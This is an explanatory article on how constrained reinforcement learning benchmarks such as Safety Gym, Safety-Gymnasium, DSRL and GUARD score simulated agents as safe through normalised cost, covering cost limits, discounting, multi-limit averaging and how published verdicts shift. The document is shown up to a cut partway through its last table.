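# Normalised cost below one as the test of a safe agent in constrained reinforcement learning

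## How constrained reinforcement learning scores an agent as safe

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records breaches of a safety rule. The agent must earn as much reward as possible while keeping its total cost within a limit. Researchers mostly use simulated tasks, such as steering a robot around obstacles or a car through traffic, and compare their algorithms on shared benchmarks. Many results tables give a single safety figure for each algorithm on each task, the normalised cost, which is the average cost of a run divided by the limit. An agent counts as safe if this figure is below one.

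In a table of normalised costs, "safe" is a technical term. How much a reader can learn from it about the agent's conduct depends on what is averaged and how the limit is set.

### A robot among hazards

In one example, a small simulated robot on a flat floor should reach a goal and stay out of the hazard zones around it. The agent is the program that controls the robot. At each time step, the agent observes the robot's surroundings and picks an action, here a pair of numbers that sets the robot's movement. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action based on what it observes. The policy may involve chance, giving each possible action a probability.

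An episode is one run of the task from start to end. The robot earns reward for progress towards the goal. Suppose each step inside a hazard zone has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0. If the robot spends ten steps of an episode inside hazard zones, the episodic cost is 10, whether those steps were in one zone or several.

Tasks of this kind come from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) presented as a common test bed. The simulator draws a new layout of goal and obstacles at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. The score also depends partly on luck, because the straight path to the goal may be clear in one episode and cross a hazard zone in the next.

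A separate cost lets the designer state a safety requirement directly, such as no more than 25 steps in a hazard zone per episode, on average, and leave the algorithm to find the trade-off with reward. The designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each such step, but Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training. The robot will keep cutting through the zones if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too large.

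### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard formal model for this set-up is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function and a distribution of starting states. The CMDP adds a cost function and a limit on cost. The most relevant version here is from *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024). The paper's benchmark, DSRL, covers offline safe reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from recorded episodes without acting in the environment during training. DSRL contains 38 datasets with more than 75,000 episodes from simulated robots and driving.

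In their notation, an episode τ of T steps has the total reward R(τ) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T and the total cost C(τ) = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T. No step cost is negative. With κ for the cost limit and π for the policy, the problem is:

maximise E[R(τ)] over all policies π, subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

The E stands for the expected value, the average over all the episodes the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. Episodes vary because the starting layout, the environment's response to each action and the policy's own choices can all involve chance. The constraint therefore applies to the policy as a whole, and a single episode may have a cost above κ if lower-cost episodes keep the average from exceeding κ. An average exactly equal to κ also satisfies the constraint.

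Ray and colleagues mention other constraints that fit the same framework, including limits on the probability of a costly episode, limits on the average over the worst episodes and separate limits for every state. DSRL uses the expected-cost constraint, which the below-one criterion tests. People set κ by hand before training, and Ray and colleagues call such a threshold "a human-selected hyperparameter".

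### Normalised reward and normalised cost

Raw totals do not compare well across tasks. A reward of 20 may be excellent on one task and poor on another, and a cost of 20 means one thing under a limit of 10 and another under a limit of 80. Liu and colleagues therefore rescale both totals, in different ways. For the reward:

normalised reward = (R_π − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

Here R_π is the reward the policy earned in evaluation, and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest empirical returns for the task. A return of r_min scores 0 and a return of r_max scores 1, but an agent can score outside that range. On HalfCheetahVelocity, where a simulated runner must keep to a speed limit, one algorithm scored 1.05, and on the similar AntVelocity task two algorithms scored −1.01.

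For the cost, the formula is:

normalised cost = (C_π + ε) / (κ + ε)

C_π is the average episodic cost in evaluation, and κ is the cost limit. The small positive number ε prevents division by zero when the limit is zero. For every other limit, Liu and colleagues set ε = 0, so the formula reduces to N = C_π / κ, the cost as a multiple of the limit.

Liu and colleagues say only that they normalise reward and cost differently "to better distinguish the results". A fuller reason may be that cost has a natural pass mark, the limit, while reward has none. It is therefore useful to compare reward with the worst and best returns on record, but scaling cost by its recorded range would put the limit in a different place on each task. The highest recorded cost of an episode is 100 on PointGoal1 (DSRL's version of the robot among hazards) and 250 on HalfCheetahVelocity. If zero were the bottom of both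 scales, a limit of 40 would fall at 0.40 on the first task and at 0.16 on the second. Dividing by the limit puts it at 1 on both.

The formulas are slightly different in the preprint, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), which has the same title. It multiplies the normalised reward by 100, although its tables use the scale from 0 to 1, and it keeps ε in the normalised cost for every limit. For a positive limit, ε moves the normalised cost slightly towards 1 but does not change whether the agent counts as safe, since C + ε is smaller than κ + ε exactly when C is smaller than κ.

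### From step costs to a verdict

Suppose the robot's cost limit is 25 and an evaluator runs the trained policy for five episodes, in which the robot spends 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps inside a hazard zone. Each of those steps has a cost of 1, so the episodic costs are also 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40.

average episodic cost = (0 + 10 + 20 + 30 + 40) / 5 = 20

N = 20 / 25 = 0.8

The score is below one, so the agent counts as safe, even though two of its five episodes went over the limit. The evaluator could also divide each episode's cost by the limit of 25 before averaging. This gives 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, and the mean is again 0.8. The order matters only when a benchmark pools runs under several limits, as DSRL does.

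Reward does not affect this verdict. If the reference returns for the task were 0 and 30 and the robot earned 18 on average, its normalised reward would be 0.6. It would still count as safe if its normalised reward were 0.1 and its cost were the same.

### When the limit is zero

Some safety rules tolerate no breach at all. With κ = 0 the cost formula becomes:

N = (C + ε) / ε = 1 + C / ε

An agent that incurs no cost in any episode scores exactly 1, the lowest possible score, so no agent can pass a test that requires a normalised cost below 1. The right test here is a normalised cost of at most 1, which only an agent with no cost passes, as the original constraint E[C] ≤ 0 requires.

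The wording of the test varies between published tables. Liu and colleagues count agents as safe when the normalised cost "is smaller than 1". Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, mark an agent as unsafe when the figure "is greater than 1", so exactly 1 passes. With a positive limit, the two rules differ only when there is an exact tie, such as an average cost of 25 against a limit of 25. No individual score in either paper's main table is exactly 1, and the limits in DSRL's evaluation run from 10 to 80, so no verdict there depends on the choice of rule. The choice would matter a good deal to a benchmark that combined the "smaller than 1" rule with a zero limit.

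When the limit is zero, scores above 1 also lose their usual meaning. An average cost of 0.5 gives N = 1.5 if ε is 1, and N = 6 if ε is 0.1. The agent's behaviour is the same in both cases, and the scores differ only because of ε, which is there only to avoid division by zero.

### How to read a DSRL table

The main table of Liu and colleagues has a row for each task and two columns, reward and cost, for each of seven algorithms. Bold type marks safe agents, whose normalised cost is below 1. Grey marks unsafe ones. Blue marks the safe agent with the highest reward. The row for PointGoal1 shows how the rule works:

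| Algorithm | How it learns from the recorded data | Normalised reward | Normalised cost | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | imitates all episodes | 0.65 | 0.95 | safe |
| BC-Safe | imitates only episodes that satisfy the constraint | 0.43 | 0.54 | safe |
| CDT | models episodes as sequences | 0.69 | 1.12 | unsafe |
| BCQ-Lag | Q-learning with an adaptive cost penalty | 0.71 | 0.98 | safe, highest reward |
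| BEAR-Lag | Q-learning with an adaptive cost penalty | 0.74 | 1.18 | unsafe |
| CPQ | Q-learning with penalties for constraint violations | 0.57 | 0.35 | safe |
| COptiDICE | corrects for the mix of behaviour in the data | 0.49 | 1.66 | unsafe |

(Q-learning methods estimate the future reward and the future cost that follow from each action, and prefer actions with good estimates.)

BEAR-Lag earned the most reward in the row, but its cost is 18% above the limit, so it is excluded. Among the four remaining agents, BCQ-Lag has the highest reward and is marked in blue. Only agents that meet the cost limit are ranked by reward. This matches the order of importance that Liu and colleagues set out for evaluation, in which compliance with the safety rules comes before reward.

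Once an agent's cost is below the limit, lowering it further does not improve the agent's ranking. CPQ has a cost of 0.35 and BCQ-Lag has a cost of 0.98, yet CPQ ranks behind both BCQ-Lag and BC-All because they earned more reward. According to the table's caption, lower cost is better only down to the threshold of 1. This gives developers a reason to tune an algorithm so that its cost rises to the limit, since a detour around a hazard zone usually takes time that the robot could use to reach the goal.

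An agent can pass the test without being useful. On AntVelocity, BEAR-Lag and CPQ both count as safe because their normalised cost is 0.00, but their normalised reward is −1.01, far below the lowest reference return. Only the reward column distinguishes them from BC-Safe and CDT, which also count as safe on this task, with costs of 0.29 and 0.39, but reached a reward of 0.98.

Each figure in the table is a mean over 180 evaluation episodes, 20 for each combination of three independent training runs (seeds) and three cost limits. The colour depends only on the mean, although Liu and colleagues print a standard deviation beside it. For BCQ-Lag on PointGoal1, the mean is 0.98 and the standard deviation is 0.46.

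### Discounted cost in training, undiscounted cost in the score

The cost that an algorithm limits in training is often a different sum from the one that the benchmark reports. Much of the literature defines the constraint on discounted cost, in which a cost at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, for a discount factor γ slightly below 1. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced one of the algorithms that Liu and colleagues used to generate their data, limits this discounted sum. More recently, *CSPO* (2026) uses an equivalent definition, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the cost its own discount factor. Wei and colleagues also state their constraint on discounted cost, but they report normalised cost against a threshold of 1. In the *DSRL* software, both the target cost and the episode's cost are undiscounted sums, so every step counts in full.

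The discounted and undiscounted costs can differ greatly. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the robot spends 25 consecutive steps in a hazard zone. The discounted cost is about 22 if those steps come at the start of the episode, but about 0.15 if they begin at step 500. The undiscounted cost is 25 in both cases.

A limit on one sum must therefore be converted before it is used for the other. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) states its problem in terms of total return but notes that in practice one often optimises the discounted return. It multiplies a per-step target by 1/(1 − γ), the value to which the sum of discounts converges. For the robot, a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps is 0.025 per step, which multiplied by 100 gives a discounted limit of 2.5. This conversion is accurate if cost arrives at a steady rate, but otherwise the discounted limit can be too loose or too strict.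 A robot that spends 60 consecutive steps in hazard zones from step 500 onwards has a discounted cost of about 0.3, well within the discounted limit, but a normalised cost of 60/25 = 2.4. A robot that spends its first ten steps in a hazard zone and none after that has a discounted cost of about 9.6, nearly four times the discounted limit, but a normalised cost of 0.4.

Algorithms keep the discount partly because it makes learning more stable. A Q-learning method estimates the future cost of an action as the immediate cost plus γ times the estimate for what follows. An error in a later estimate therefore shrinks with every step back towards the present if γ is below 1, but not if γ equals 1. *SaFormer* (2023), which proposed a sequence-modelling algorithm like CDT, compared the two settings on simulated locomotion tasks. With discounted cost and a limit of 400, the new algorithm and the existing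 ones were competitive, although the Lagrangian version of BCQ oscillated and rarely met the constraint. With undiscounted cost and a limit of 4,300, the Lagrangian version of BCQ and CPQ became extremely unstable and produced policies that broke the constraint, which the paper attributes to Q-learning itself. The comparison comes from a paper proposing a rival method, and it does not isolate the effect of discounting because the limit changed too. It does suggest that meeting a limit on discounted cost is weak evidence of meeting one on undiscounted cost, which determines whether a DSRL score falls below one.

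## Benchmark documents: why the criterion was adopted and how limits are chosen

In DSRL's tables, a normalised cost of 1 means that an agent's average cost equals the limit. Other benchmarks have published normalised costs with a different denominator, so a score below one in those benchmarks does not mean that the agent met its limit. The benchmark designers explain at some length why an agent should have a cost limit, but say much less about why the limit should be 25 or 40.

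### Safety Gym and the first common protocol

Before 2019, researchers had no agreed way to compare constrained algorithms. Ray and colleagues recount that some papers plotted average cost during training and preferred the algorithm whose curve had fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Others counted how often an agent entered an undesired state over all of training. When OpenAI announced its *Safety Gym* benchmark in 2019, it emphasised safety during learning and gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

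Safety Gym has 18 environments with constraints, one for each combination of three simulated robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. The robots are Point (simple and steerable), Car (wheeled) and Doggo (four-legged). The tasks are to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a goal. The harder level has more obstacles and hazards. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that satisfies the constraint above every agent that does not, however much reward the unsafe agent earned. The later DSRL benchmark uses the same order of priorities.

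The Safety Gym software reports costs but contains no cost limit. Ray and colleagues chose a limit of 25 for all 18 environments in their own experiments. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and each unsafe step has a cost of 1, whatever made it unsafe. An agent at the limit therefore breaks a safety rule in 2.5% of its steps on average.

### What the cost is divided by

To average results over many environments, Ray and colleagues needed a common scale. They did not divide the cost by the limit. They measured how far an agent went over the limit, and divided that excess by the excess of an agent trained for reward alone:

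normalised violation = max(0, C − κ) / max(ε, C_PPO − κ)

C_PPO is the average episodic cost of an agent trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, without any information about cost. ε is one millionth. On this scale a pass is 0, "or within noise of zero", and 1 means that the agent exceeded the limit by as much as the PPO agent did. Costs below the limit count as 0, so an agent cannot offset an excess in one environment by staying far under the limit in another.

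Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, a benchmark built on Safety Gym with more robots and more kinds of hazard, use a simpler ratio:

normalised cost = C / C_TRPO

Here C_TRPO is the cost of Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), another algorithm that maximises reward alone. The limit does not appear in the formula, so a value below one means only that the agent had a lower cost than TRPO. Dividing by the limit would not have worked in GUARD, because Zhao and colleagues give every constrained algorithm a target cost of zero.

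*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), Peking University's successor to Safety Gym, still divides reward by the reward of unconstrained PPO, but it divides cost by a cost limit of 25 and sets the threshold at 1.00. Its tables show breaches in grey, compliance in black, and the compliant agent with the highest reward in green. DSRL, from the same year, uses nearly the same colour scheme and also divides cost by the cost limit.

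The choice of denominator can change how a reader takes the same behaviour. Suppose the limit is 25 and the unconstrained agent, whether trained with PPO or TRPO, has an average cost of 65:

| Average cost of the agent | Safety Gym's violation | GUARD's cost | Safety-Gymnasium's and DSRL's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 35 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 1.40 |
| 65 | 1 | 1 | 2.60 |

An agent with a cost of 35 exceeds the limit by 40%, yet two of its three scores are below one. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is a published example. Its normalised violation averaged 0.593 over Safety Gym's 18 environments, which would count as safe under the below-one criterion, but Ray and colleagues concluded that it failed to satisfy the constraints fully in virtually all of them. They were content with two Lagrangian methods, which raise or lower a penalty on cost during training and had average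 violations of 0.026 and 0.018.

A denominator that comes from another agent also changes with the task. Zhao and colleagues report that TRPO's cost rises significantly when "ghosts", hazards that move towards the robot, replace static hazards. They also find that most of the constrained algorithms behave more safely in this harder setting, judging by normalised cost. The normalised figures alone do not support that conclusion. If TRPO's cost rose from 10 to 40 and a constrained agent's cost rose from 5 to 12, the agent's normalised cost would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 although it breached the rule more than twice as often.

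Dividing by the limit avoids this problem, since κ stays the same whatever other agents do, but other summaries can still hide whether an algorithm meets the limit. When Ji and colleagues compare their implementations with older ones, they also report the mean normalised reward over ten tasks divided by the mean normalised cost. An algorithm with a reward of 0.8 and a cost of 1.3 would score 0.62 on this ratio, although it exceeds the limit on average. It would rank ahead of an algorithm with a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0.9, which stays below the limit on average but would score 0.56.

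### The reasons for a limit on average cost

The below-one criterion tests the same expected-cost constraint that the algorithms are trained to satisfy, which is a good reason to use it for comparing constrained algorithms. A benchmark that scored them on, say, the worst 5% of episodes would test a requirement that was not part of their training. This does not establish that the expected-cost constraint was the right requirement to start from.

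Ray and colleagues justify the formal model itself by pointing to safety engineering, where making a system safe means keeping it away from the circumstances that lead to harm. They also conjecture, without testing it, that safety rules could be easier to learn and to transfer between jobs if they are in a cost function separate from the reward. For example, a reward for assembling one kind of product is little help to a robot learning to assemble another, but a rule against striking a human applies to both jobs.

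They also answer an objection from researchers who work on alignment, the problem of getting an agent to behave as its user intends. These researchers object that constraints only move the problem, because a designer who can write a faulty reward function can write a faulty cost function too. Ray and colleagues accept that people must still specify the costs, but reply that methods for learning a reward function from human data can also learn a cost function, so the two approaches are compatible. This defends constraints as a research tool, but the objection still matters when interpreting a score, because a normalised cost includes only the breaches that the cost function was written to detect.

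Ray and colleagues also argue that a safety requirement is generally satisfied at some point, beyond which reducing the measured quantity no longer makes the system "meaningfully or usefully safer". The limit marks that point. This would justify DSRL's practice of ignoring differences in normalised cost below one. However, it assumes that someone set the limit where further reductions stop mattering, which may not be true of a number chosen for other reasons. A robot that spends 5 steps per episode in a hazard zone is plainly preferable to one that spends 24, if the zones stand for anything harmful and both robots do the task equally well.

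Comparison across tasks is a more practical benefit. Ji and colleagues cover 54 environments and 16 algorithms, with raw costs from zero to nearly 1,000 per episode. A single threshold lets readers see at once which entries comply with the stated limits.

A positive limit also lets a benchmark distinguish between algorithms on tasks where almost none can avoid every breach. Zhao and colleagues give some evidence of this difficulty in GUARD, where CPO, a related method called PCPO and the Lagrangian methods had trouble reaching zero violations even with the target cost set to zero. Methods that correct each proposed action before the robot carries it out sometimes reduced cost further, but they could lose reward in doing so and did badly on robots with many joints. If a pass required zero cost, a table for such tasks might show only failures, and an algorithm that reduced cost by 90% would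 get the same result as one that ignored cost.

This last reason is about what algorithms can currently do, so it explains why a benchmark would have a positive limit but cannot show that the breaches within the limit are acceptable.

### Harms that add up

For some harms, a limit on the average total is a sensible safety requirement in itself. Gearbox wear and a robot's energy use both accumulate over many trips, and a trip that uses a little less energy than planned offsets one that uses a little more. An operator who knows that the average is below κ knows roughly what a thousand trips will consume, and can schedule maintenance or buy electricity accordingly.

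The sum is meaningful in these cases because twice the amount does about twice the damage and no single unit is a disaster. Ray and colleagues rely on something close to the first of these conditions when they defend one of their measures, writing that "equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk", but they do not test the claim.

The claim fits some of Safety Gym's obstacles better than others. A hazard zone is a circle on the floor with no physical effect on the robot, and it could represent an area of heat or dust where every step adds a little exposure. The environments also contain vases, which represent fragile objects, and gremlins, which are moving objects that the robot must not touch. Driving carefully in later episodes does not repair a broken object. The evaluation combines all of these obstacles into a single constraint, with a cost of 1 for any unsafe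 step, so the same 25 units can come from exposure or from collisions.

### Where the limits come from

The four benchmarks use these limits:

| Benchmark | Cost limit per episode | Reason given for the value | Meaning of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym (2019) | 25 | none | no excess over the limit |
| Safety-Gymnasium (2023) | 25 | none in the main text | average cost within the limit |
| DSRL (2023) | 20, 40 and 80 on Safety-Gymnasium tasks; 10, 20 and 40 on BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive tasks | none for the values, only for using several | average cost below the limit |
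| GUARD (2023) | 0 as the training target | the aim is zero violations | no pass mark; 1 is the cost of unconstrained TRPO |

Ray and colleagues give the limit of 25 in their paragraph on hyperparameters (settings fixed before training), alongside neural network size and steps per batch. They say they hand-tuned the settings for each class of algorithm to get reasonable performance, but they do not connect the 25 to any amount of harm or to the cost a careful human operator would incur.

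Safety-Gymnasium inherited robots and tasks from Safety Gym, and Ji and colleagues kept its cost limit too. They had a practical reason, although they do not state it. One of their tables compares their versions of several algorithms with older code, including the code OpenAI released with Safety Gym, and this comparison works only if all the versions have the same limit. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) likewise tested the algorithms in *OmniSafe*, a software library with dozens of constrained algorithms, on Safety Gym and speed-limit tasks to confirm that their implementations matched the results in the original papers. Such checks are good scientific practice, and they also give researchers a reason to keep a limit once people have published results under it.

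Liu and colleagues train and test every algorithm under three limits for each DSRL task, rather than the usual single limit, to see whether it can adapt to different safety requirements. They compare this method to Average Precision, which summarises a classifier's performance over a range of decision thresholds. Testing adaptability is a sound reason for using several limits, since an algorithm that works only at a limit of 25 would be of little use to a designer who needs 10.

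Liu and colleagues do not explain how they chose the values. In each set of three, every limit is double the one before, and the limits for BulletSafetyGym and the driving simulator MetaDrive are half those for Safety-Gymnasium. Shorter episodes leave less time to accumulate cost, which could justify lower limits in BulletSafetyGym, but the paper mentions episode length only as a possible reason why algorithms stay safe more easily there. The highest limit is very lenient for some tasks. On PointGoal1, where the highest recorded episode cost is 100, an agent with an average cost of 79 would pass under the limit of 80.

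The limits affect how some agents are trained as well as how they are scored. A higher limit lets DSRL's BC-Safe imitate more of the recorded episodes, including some with more breaches, and makes the test easier to pass.

GUARD's limit of zero is the only value in the table with a stated link to safety. Zhao and colleagues chose it because they want agents to commit no violations. It is also the only one that its benchmark does not use as a pass mark.

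### The same limit on different tasks

A limit of 25 is more demanding in some tasks than in others. The next table uses the Safety-Gymnasium results to show, for five tasks, how much an agent must reduce its cost, compared with unconstrained PPO, to meet the limit. The last two columns cover the eight constrained algorithms that Ji and colleagues tested, and give reward as a share of PPO's.

| Task | PPO's average cost | Reduction needed | Algorithms within the limit | Range of rewards |
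|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoggoPush1 | 33 | 24% | 6 of 8 | 0.09 to 0.64 |
| PointGoal1 | 48 | 48% | 4 of 8 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| RacecarButton1 | 343 | 93% | 0 of 8 | −0.16 to 0.02 |
| CarButton1 | 402 | 94% | 2 of 8 | −0.19 to 0.08 |
| HopperVel | 550 | 95% | 8 of 8 | 0.58 to 0.73 |

HopperVel and CarButton1 require almost the same reduction in cost, but the results differ greatly. In HopperVel, a one-legged runner must keep to a speed limit, and it can slow down to comply while still moving forward and earning reward. All eight algorithms meet the limit and keep more than half of PPO's reward. In CarButton1, a wheeled robot must find and press buttons among hazard zones and moving objects, and pressing a wrong button also counts as a breach. Every constrained algorithm loses nearly all of the reward, including the six that still exceed the limit.

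A uniform limit therefore makes some tasks much better tests than others. On PointGoal1, the algorithms split evenly between passing and failing, and their rewards differ substantially, so a researcher can learn something about their relative merits. On RacecarButton1, no algorithm passes or earns a useful reward. A benchmark designer could make the comparison more informative by raising the limit on the button tasks until some algorithms passed with a reasonable reward. But the agents that passed would be no safer than before, and they would be labelled "safe" because the designer had fitted the limit to what current algorithms can do.

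The results cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from the limit and how much from the algorithms. A better algorithm might press buttons quickly and keep its cost under 25. PPO's cost is also only a rough guide to a task's difficulty, because PPO was not trained to reduce cost and its total may include breaches that would have been easy to avoid.

### A limit derived from tolerable harm

Experts in radiation protection, for example, worked out a dose limit from an estimate of harm. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations many national laws follow, advises limiting a worker's dose to an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years, and to 50 millisieverts in any single year. In 1990, the commission estimated that a dose of one sievert (1,000 millisieverts) gives an adult worker roughly a 4% chance of a fatal cancer. A worker who received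 20 millisieverts every year for 50 years would reach that dose. The commission judged a lifetime risk of about this size to be at the edge of what is tolerable in regular work.

Critics can dispute each step in that derivation, including the estimate of cancer risk, the assumption that small doses add up in proportion, and the judgement about what is tolerable. The limit can also change with the evidence. The commission replaced its earlier limit of 50 millisieverts a year with the lower average after new studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki raised the estimated risk.

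Like the below-one criterion, the radiation rule limits an average, and it does so for a harm that experts treat as additive. But it has two features that the criterion lacks. The separate cap of 50 millisieverts stops low doses in four years from offsetting a very high dose in another. Employers must also keep doses as low as they reasonably can, so a worker's dose of 19 millisieverts is not good enough if simple shielding would reduce it to 5.

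A designer could derive a limit for a real robot in the same way. Suppose each step inside a hazard zone carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone. An average of 25 such steps per episode would then mean roughly one injury every 400 episodes. If the designer could tolerate only one injury in 100,000 episodes, the limit would have to be 0.1, which is 250 times stricter.

Nobody can do this calculation for Safety Gym, because its hazard zones injure no one and have no stated probability of harm. This is a fair defence of the benchmark's designers, who needed a threshold that would force algorithms to trade reward against cost. A limit of 25 does this about as well as 20 or 30. But keeping within 25 does not correspond to any known level of risk, which limits what a pass can mean.

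### "Must not violate any safety constraints"

The benchmark papers state aims that are stricter than their scoring rules. Ray and colleagues open with examples of robots that should not physically harm humans and power-grid controllers that should not damage critical infrastructure. Liu and colleagues list four qualities to evaluate in an offline algorithm, in order of importance. The first is safety compliance, which they define as the requirement that the agent "must not violate any safety constraints" while it tries to maximise reward. The others are reward-seeking, generalisation to unfamiliar conditions, and resistance to misleading episodes in the data. Their benchmark concentrates on the first two of the four.

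On a technical reading, the definition and the score agree, because the formal constraint applies only to the average. But Liu and colleagues also use the word "violation" for single events, describing the cost function as accounting for constraint violations and the cost entries in the datasets as indicating them. If each violation in this sense costs 1, an agent on a Safety-Gymnasium task can pass while averaging just under 20, 40 or 80 violations per episode, depending on the limit. A reader who knows only the first requirement would expect a much stricter test.

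A benchmark could apply the stricter reading by reporting the share of episodes with no breach, or the share that stayed within κ. Both figures can come from the same evaluation runs as the average. Liu and colleagues acknowledge room for more sophisticated performance measures, but the additions they suggest concern changing environments and adversarial attacks, not how costs vary between episodes.

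### The cost of training

Safety Gym's protocol included the cost rate, which the main tables of Safety-Gymnasium and DSRL leave out. The cost rate is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. Ray and colleagues considered it a direct measure of safety outcomes, because a lower rate means fewer unsafe events during training. Between two agents that satisfied the constraint and had trained for equally long, they preferred one with a lower cost rate if its reward was at least as high.

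The cost rate matters because an agent may reach a safe policy only after many breaches. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, a training run that satisfies the constraint on average has a cost rate of at most 0.025. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps, so a run at that rate includes 250,000 unsafe steps. These are harmless in a simulator, but on a physical robot they could account for most of the damage the agent ever does. Ray and colleagues note that standard algorithms which learn only from fresh experience cannot avoid the problem entirely, because they must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

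Ray and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the cost rate. A run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one, and averaging over a long run can obscure a dangerous early phase. Zhao and colleagues kept the cost rate in GUARD and again reported it relative to TRPO. For Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues chart how often the episodic cost fell into bands ranging from "strongly unsafe" to "strongly safe" during training. They found that PPO with a Lagrangian penalty spent more time at both extremes than CPO. Their main score tables, however, give only the reward and cost of the trained agents.

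DSRL has a better reason to leave the measure out, because its algorithms learn offline and have no training cost to report. But Liu and colleagues produced the recorded episodes by training online algorithms in the simulators under many different cost limits, and they deliberately kept a wide variety of episodes, including high-cost ones. In a real application, people or machines would have to incur those costs before offline learning could begin, and the normalised cost of the finished agent would not include them.

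## Published score tables: how the verdict depends on the limit and on averaging

Two published sets of scores cover the same five algorithms on the same 26 DSRL tasks under different cost limits. Liu and colleagues averaged the normalised cost over limits of 20, 40 and 80 on Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 10, 20 and 40 on the rest. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) used a single limit of 10 on Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 on the rest, to mimic safety-critical applications. The next table shows on how many of the 26 tasks each algorithm has a normalised cost below one.

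| Algorithm | Safe under DSRL's limits | Safe under limits of 10 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 4 | 0 |
| CDT | 16 | 8 |
| BCQ-Lag | 4 | 0 |
| CPQ | 16 | 13 |
| COptiDICE | 6 | 2 |
| Total, out of 130 | 46 | 23 |

The number of safe verdicts halved. Twenty-five verdicts changed from safe to unsafe, and two changed the other way.

The stricter scores are still used in Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, who compare their algorithm, FOCAL, with the same five under limits of 10 and 5. On the 24 tasks that the two papers share, the average scores of the five older algorithms match those of Zheng and colleagues to the second decimal, so they are almost certainly the same results and not a second confirmation. Keswani and colleagues describe the spreads beside these averages as standard deviations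 over three training runs, but BCQ-Lag's cost spreads on CarGoal1, AntVelocity and HalfCheetahVelocity (0.50, 1.63 and 8.29) are identical to those in DSRL's main table, which come from other runs under other limits.

### The effect of averaging over three limits

Part of the difference between the two sets of scores is arithmetic. If C₁, C₂ and C₃ are an algorithm's average episodic costs under the limits κ₁, κ₂ and κ₃, its DSRL score is:

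N = (C₁/κ₁ + C₂/κ₂ + C₃/κ₃) / 3

Some algorithms take no account of the limit. BC-All imitates every recorded episode whatever the limit is, so apart from chance its average cost is the same number C all three times. The formula then simplifies:

N = C × (1/κ₁ + 1/κ₂ + 1/κ₃) / 3 = C / H

H is the harmonic mean of the three limits, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. It is 3/0.0875, or about 34.3, for the Safety-Gymnasium limits of 20, 40 and 80, and about 17.1 for limits of 10, 20 and 40. An agent that ignores the limit therefore passes on a Safety-Gymnasium task if its average cost is below about 34.3, which is not one of the three limits.

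Suppose such an agent has an average cost of 30. Its normalised cost is 1.5 under the limit of 20, 0.75 under 40 and 0.375 under 80. The mean is 0.875, so the agent counts as safe although it exceeds the strictest limit by 50%. It could exceed that limit by up to 71% and still pass.

The mean score doesn't show which limits an algorithm met, especially if the algorithm adapts to the limit. An algorithm with average costs of 59, 0 and 0 under the three limits would score 0.98 and pass, even though its cost under the strictest limit was nearly three times what was allowed. If the costs were 65, 30 and 60, it would score 1.58 and fail, despite meeting two of the three limits.

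Liu and colleagues divide the cost by each limit before averaging, so an agent with a constant cost of 40 on Safety-Gymnasium tasks scores 1.17 and fails. If they had divided the average cost by the average limit of 46.7, it would have scored 0.86 and passed. Their rule is stricter here because a unit of cost under the limit of 20 adds four times as much to the score as a unit under the limit of 80. Still, reporting the three scores in separate columns would give readers more information than a single mean, with no extra training or evaluation.

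### Separating the limit from the new training runs

BC-All does not use the limit, so its scores show how much of the change came from the limit and how much from Zheng and colleagues training new agents. The effective limits of 34.3 and 17.1 are both 3.43 times the stricter limits of 10 and 5, so every BC-All score would have risen by a factor of 3.43 if the new agents had behaved exactly like the old ones. Any difference from that factor comes from the new runs, including differences in code, settings and evaluation episodes.

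| Task | DSRL score | Implied average cost | Score predicted for limit 10 or 5 | Published score | Implied average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 0.33 | 11.3 | 1.13 | 1.54 | 15.4 |
| CarRun | 0.33 | 5.7 | 1.13 | 1.88 | 9.4 |
| CarPush2 | 0.90 | 30.9 | 3.09 | 3.89 | 38.9 |
| CarGoal2 | 1.05 | 36.0 | 3.60 | 3.30 | 33.0 |
| EasyDense (driving) | 1.94 | 33.3 | 6.65 | 1.70 | 8.5 |
| SwimmerVelocity | 4.72 | 162 | 16.18 | 2.98 | 29.8 |

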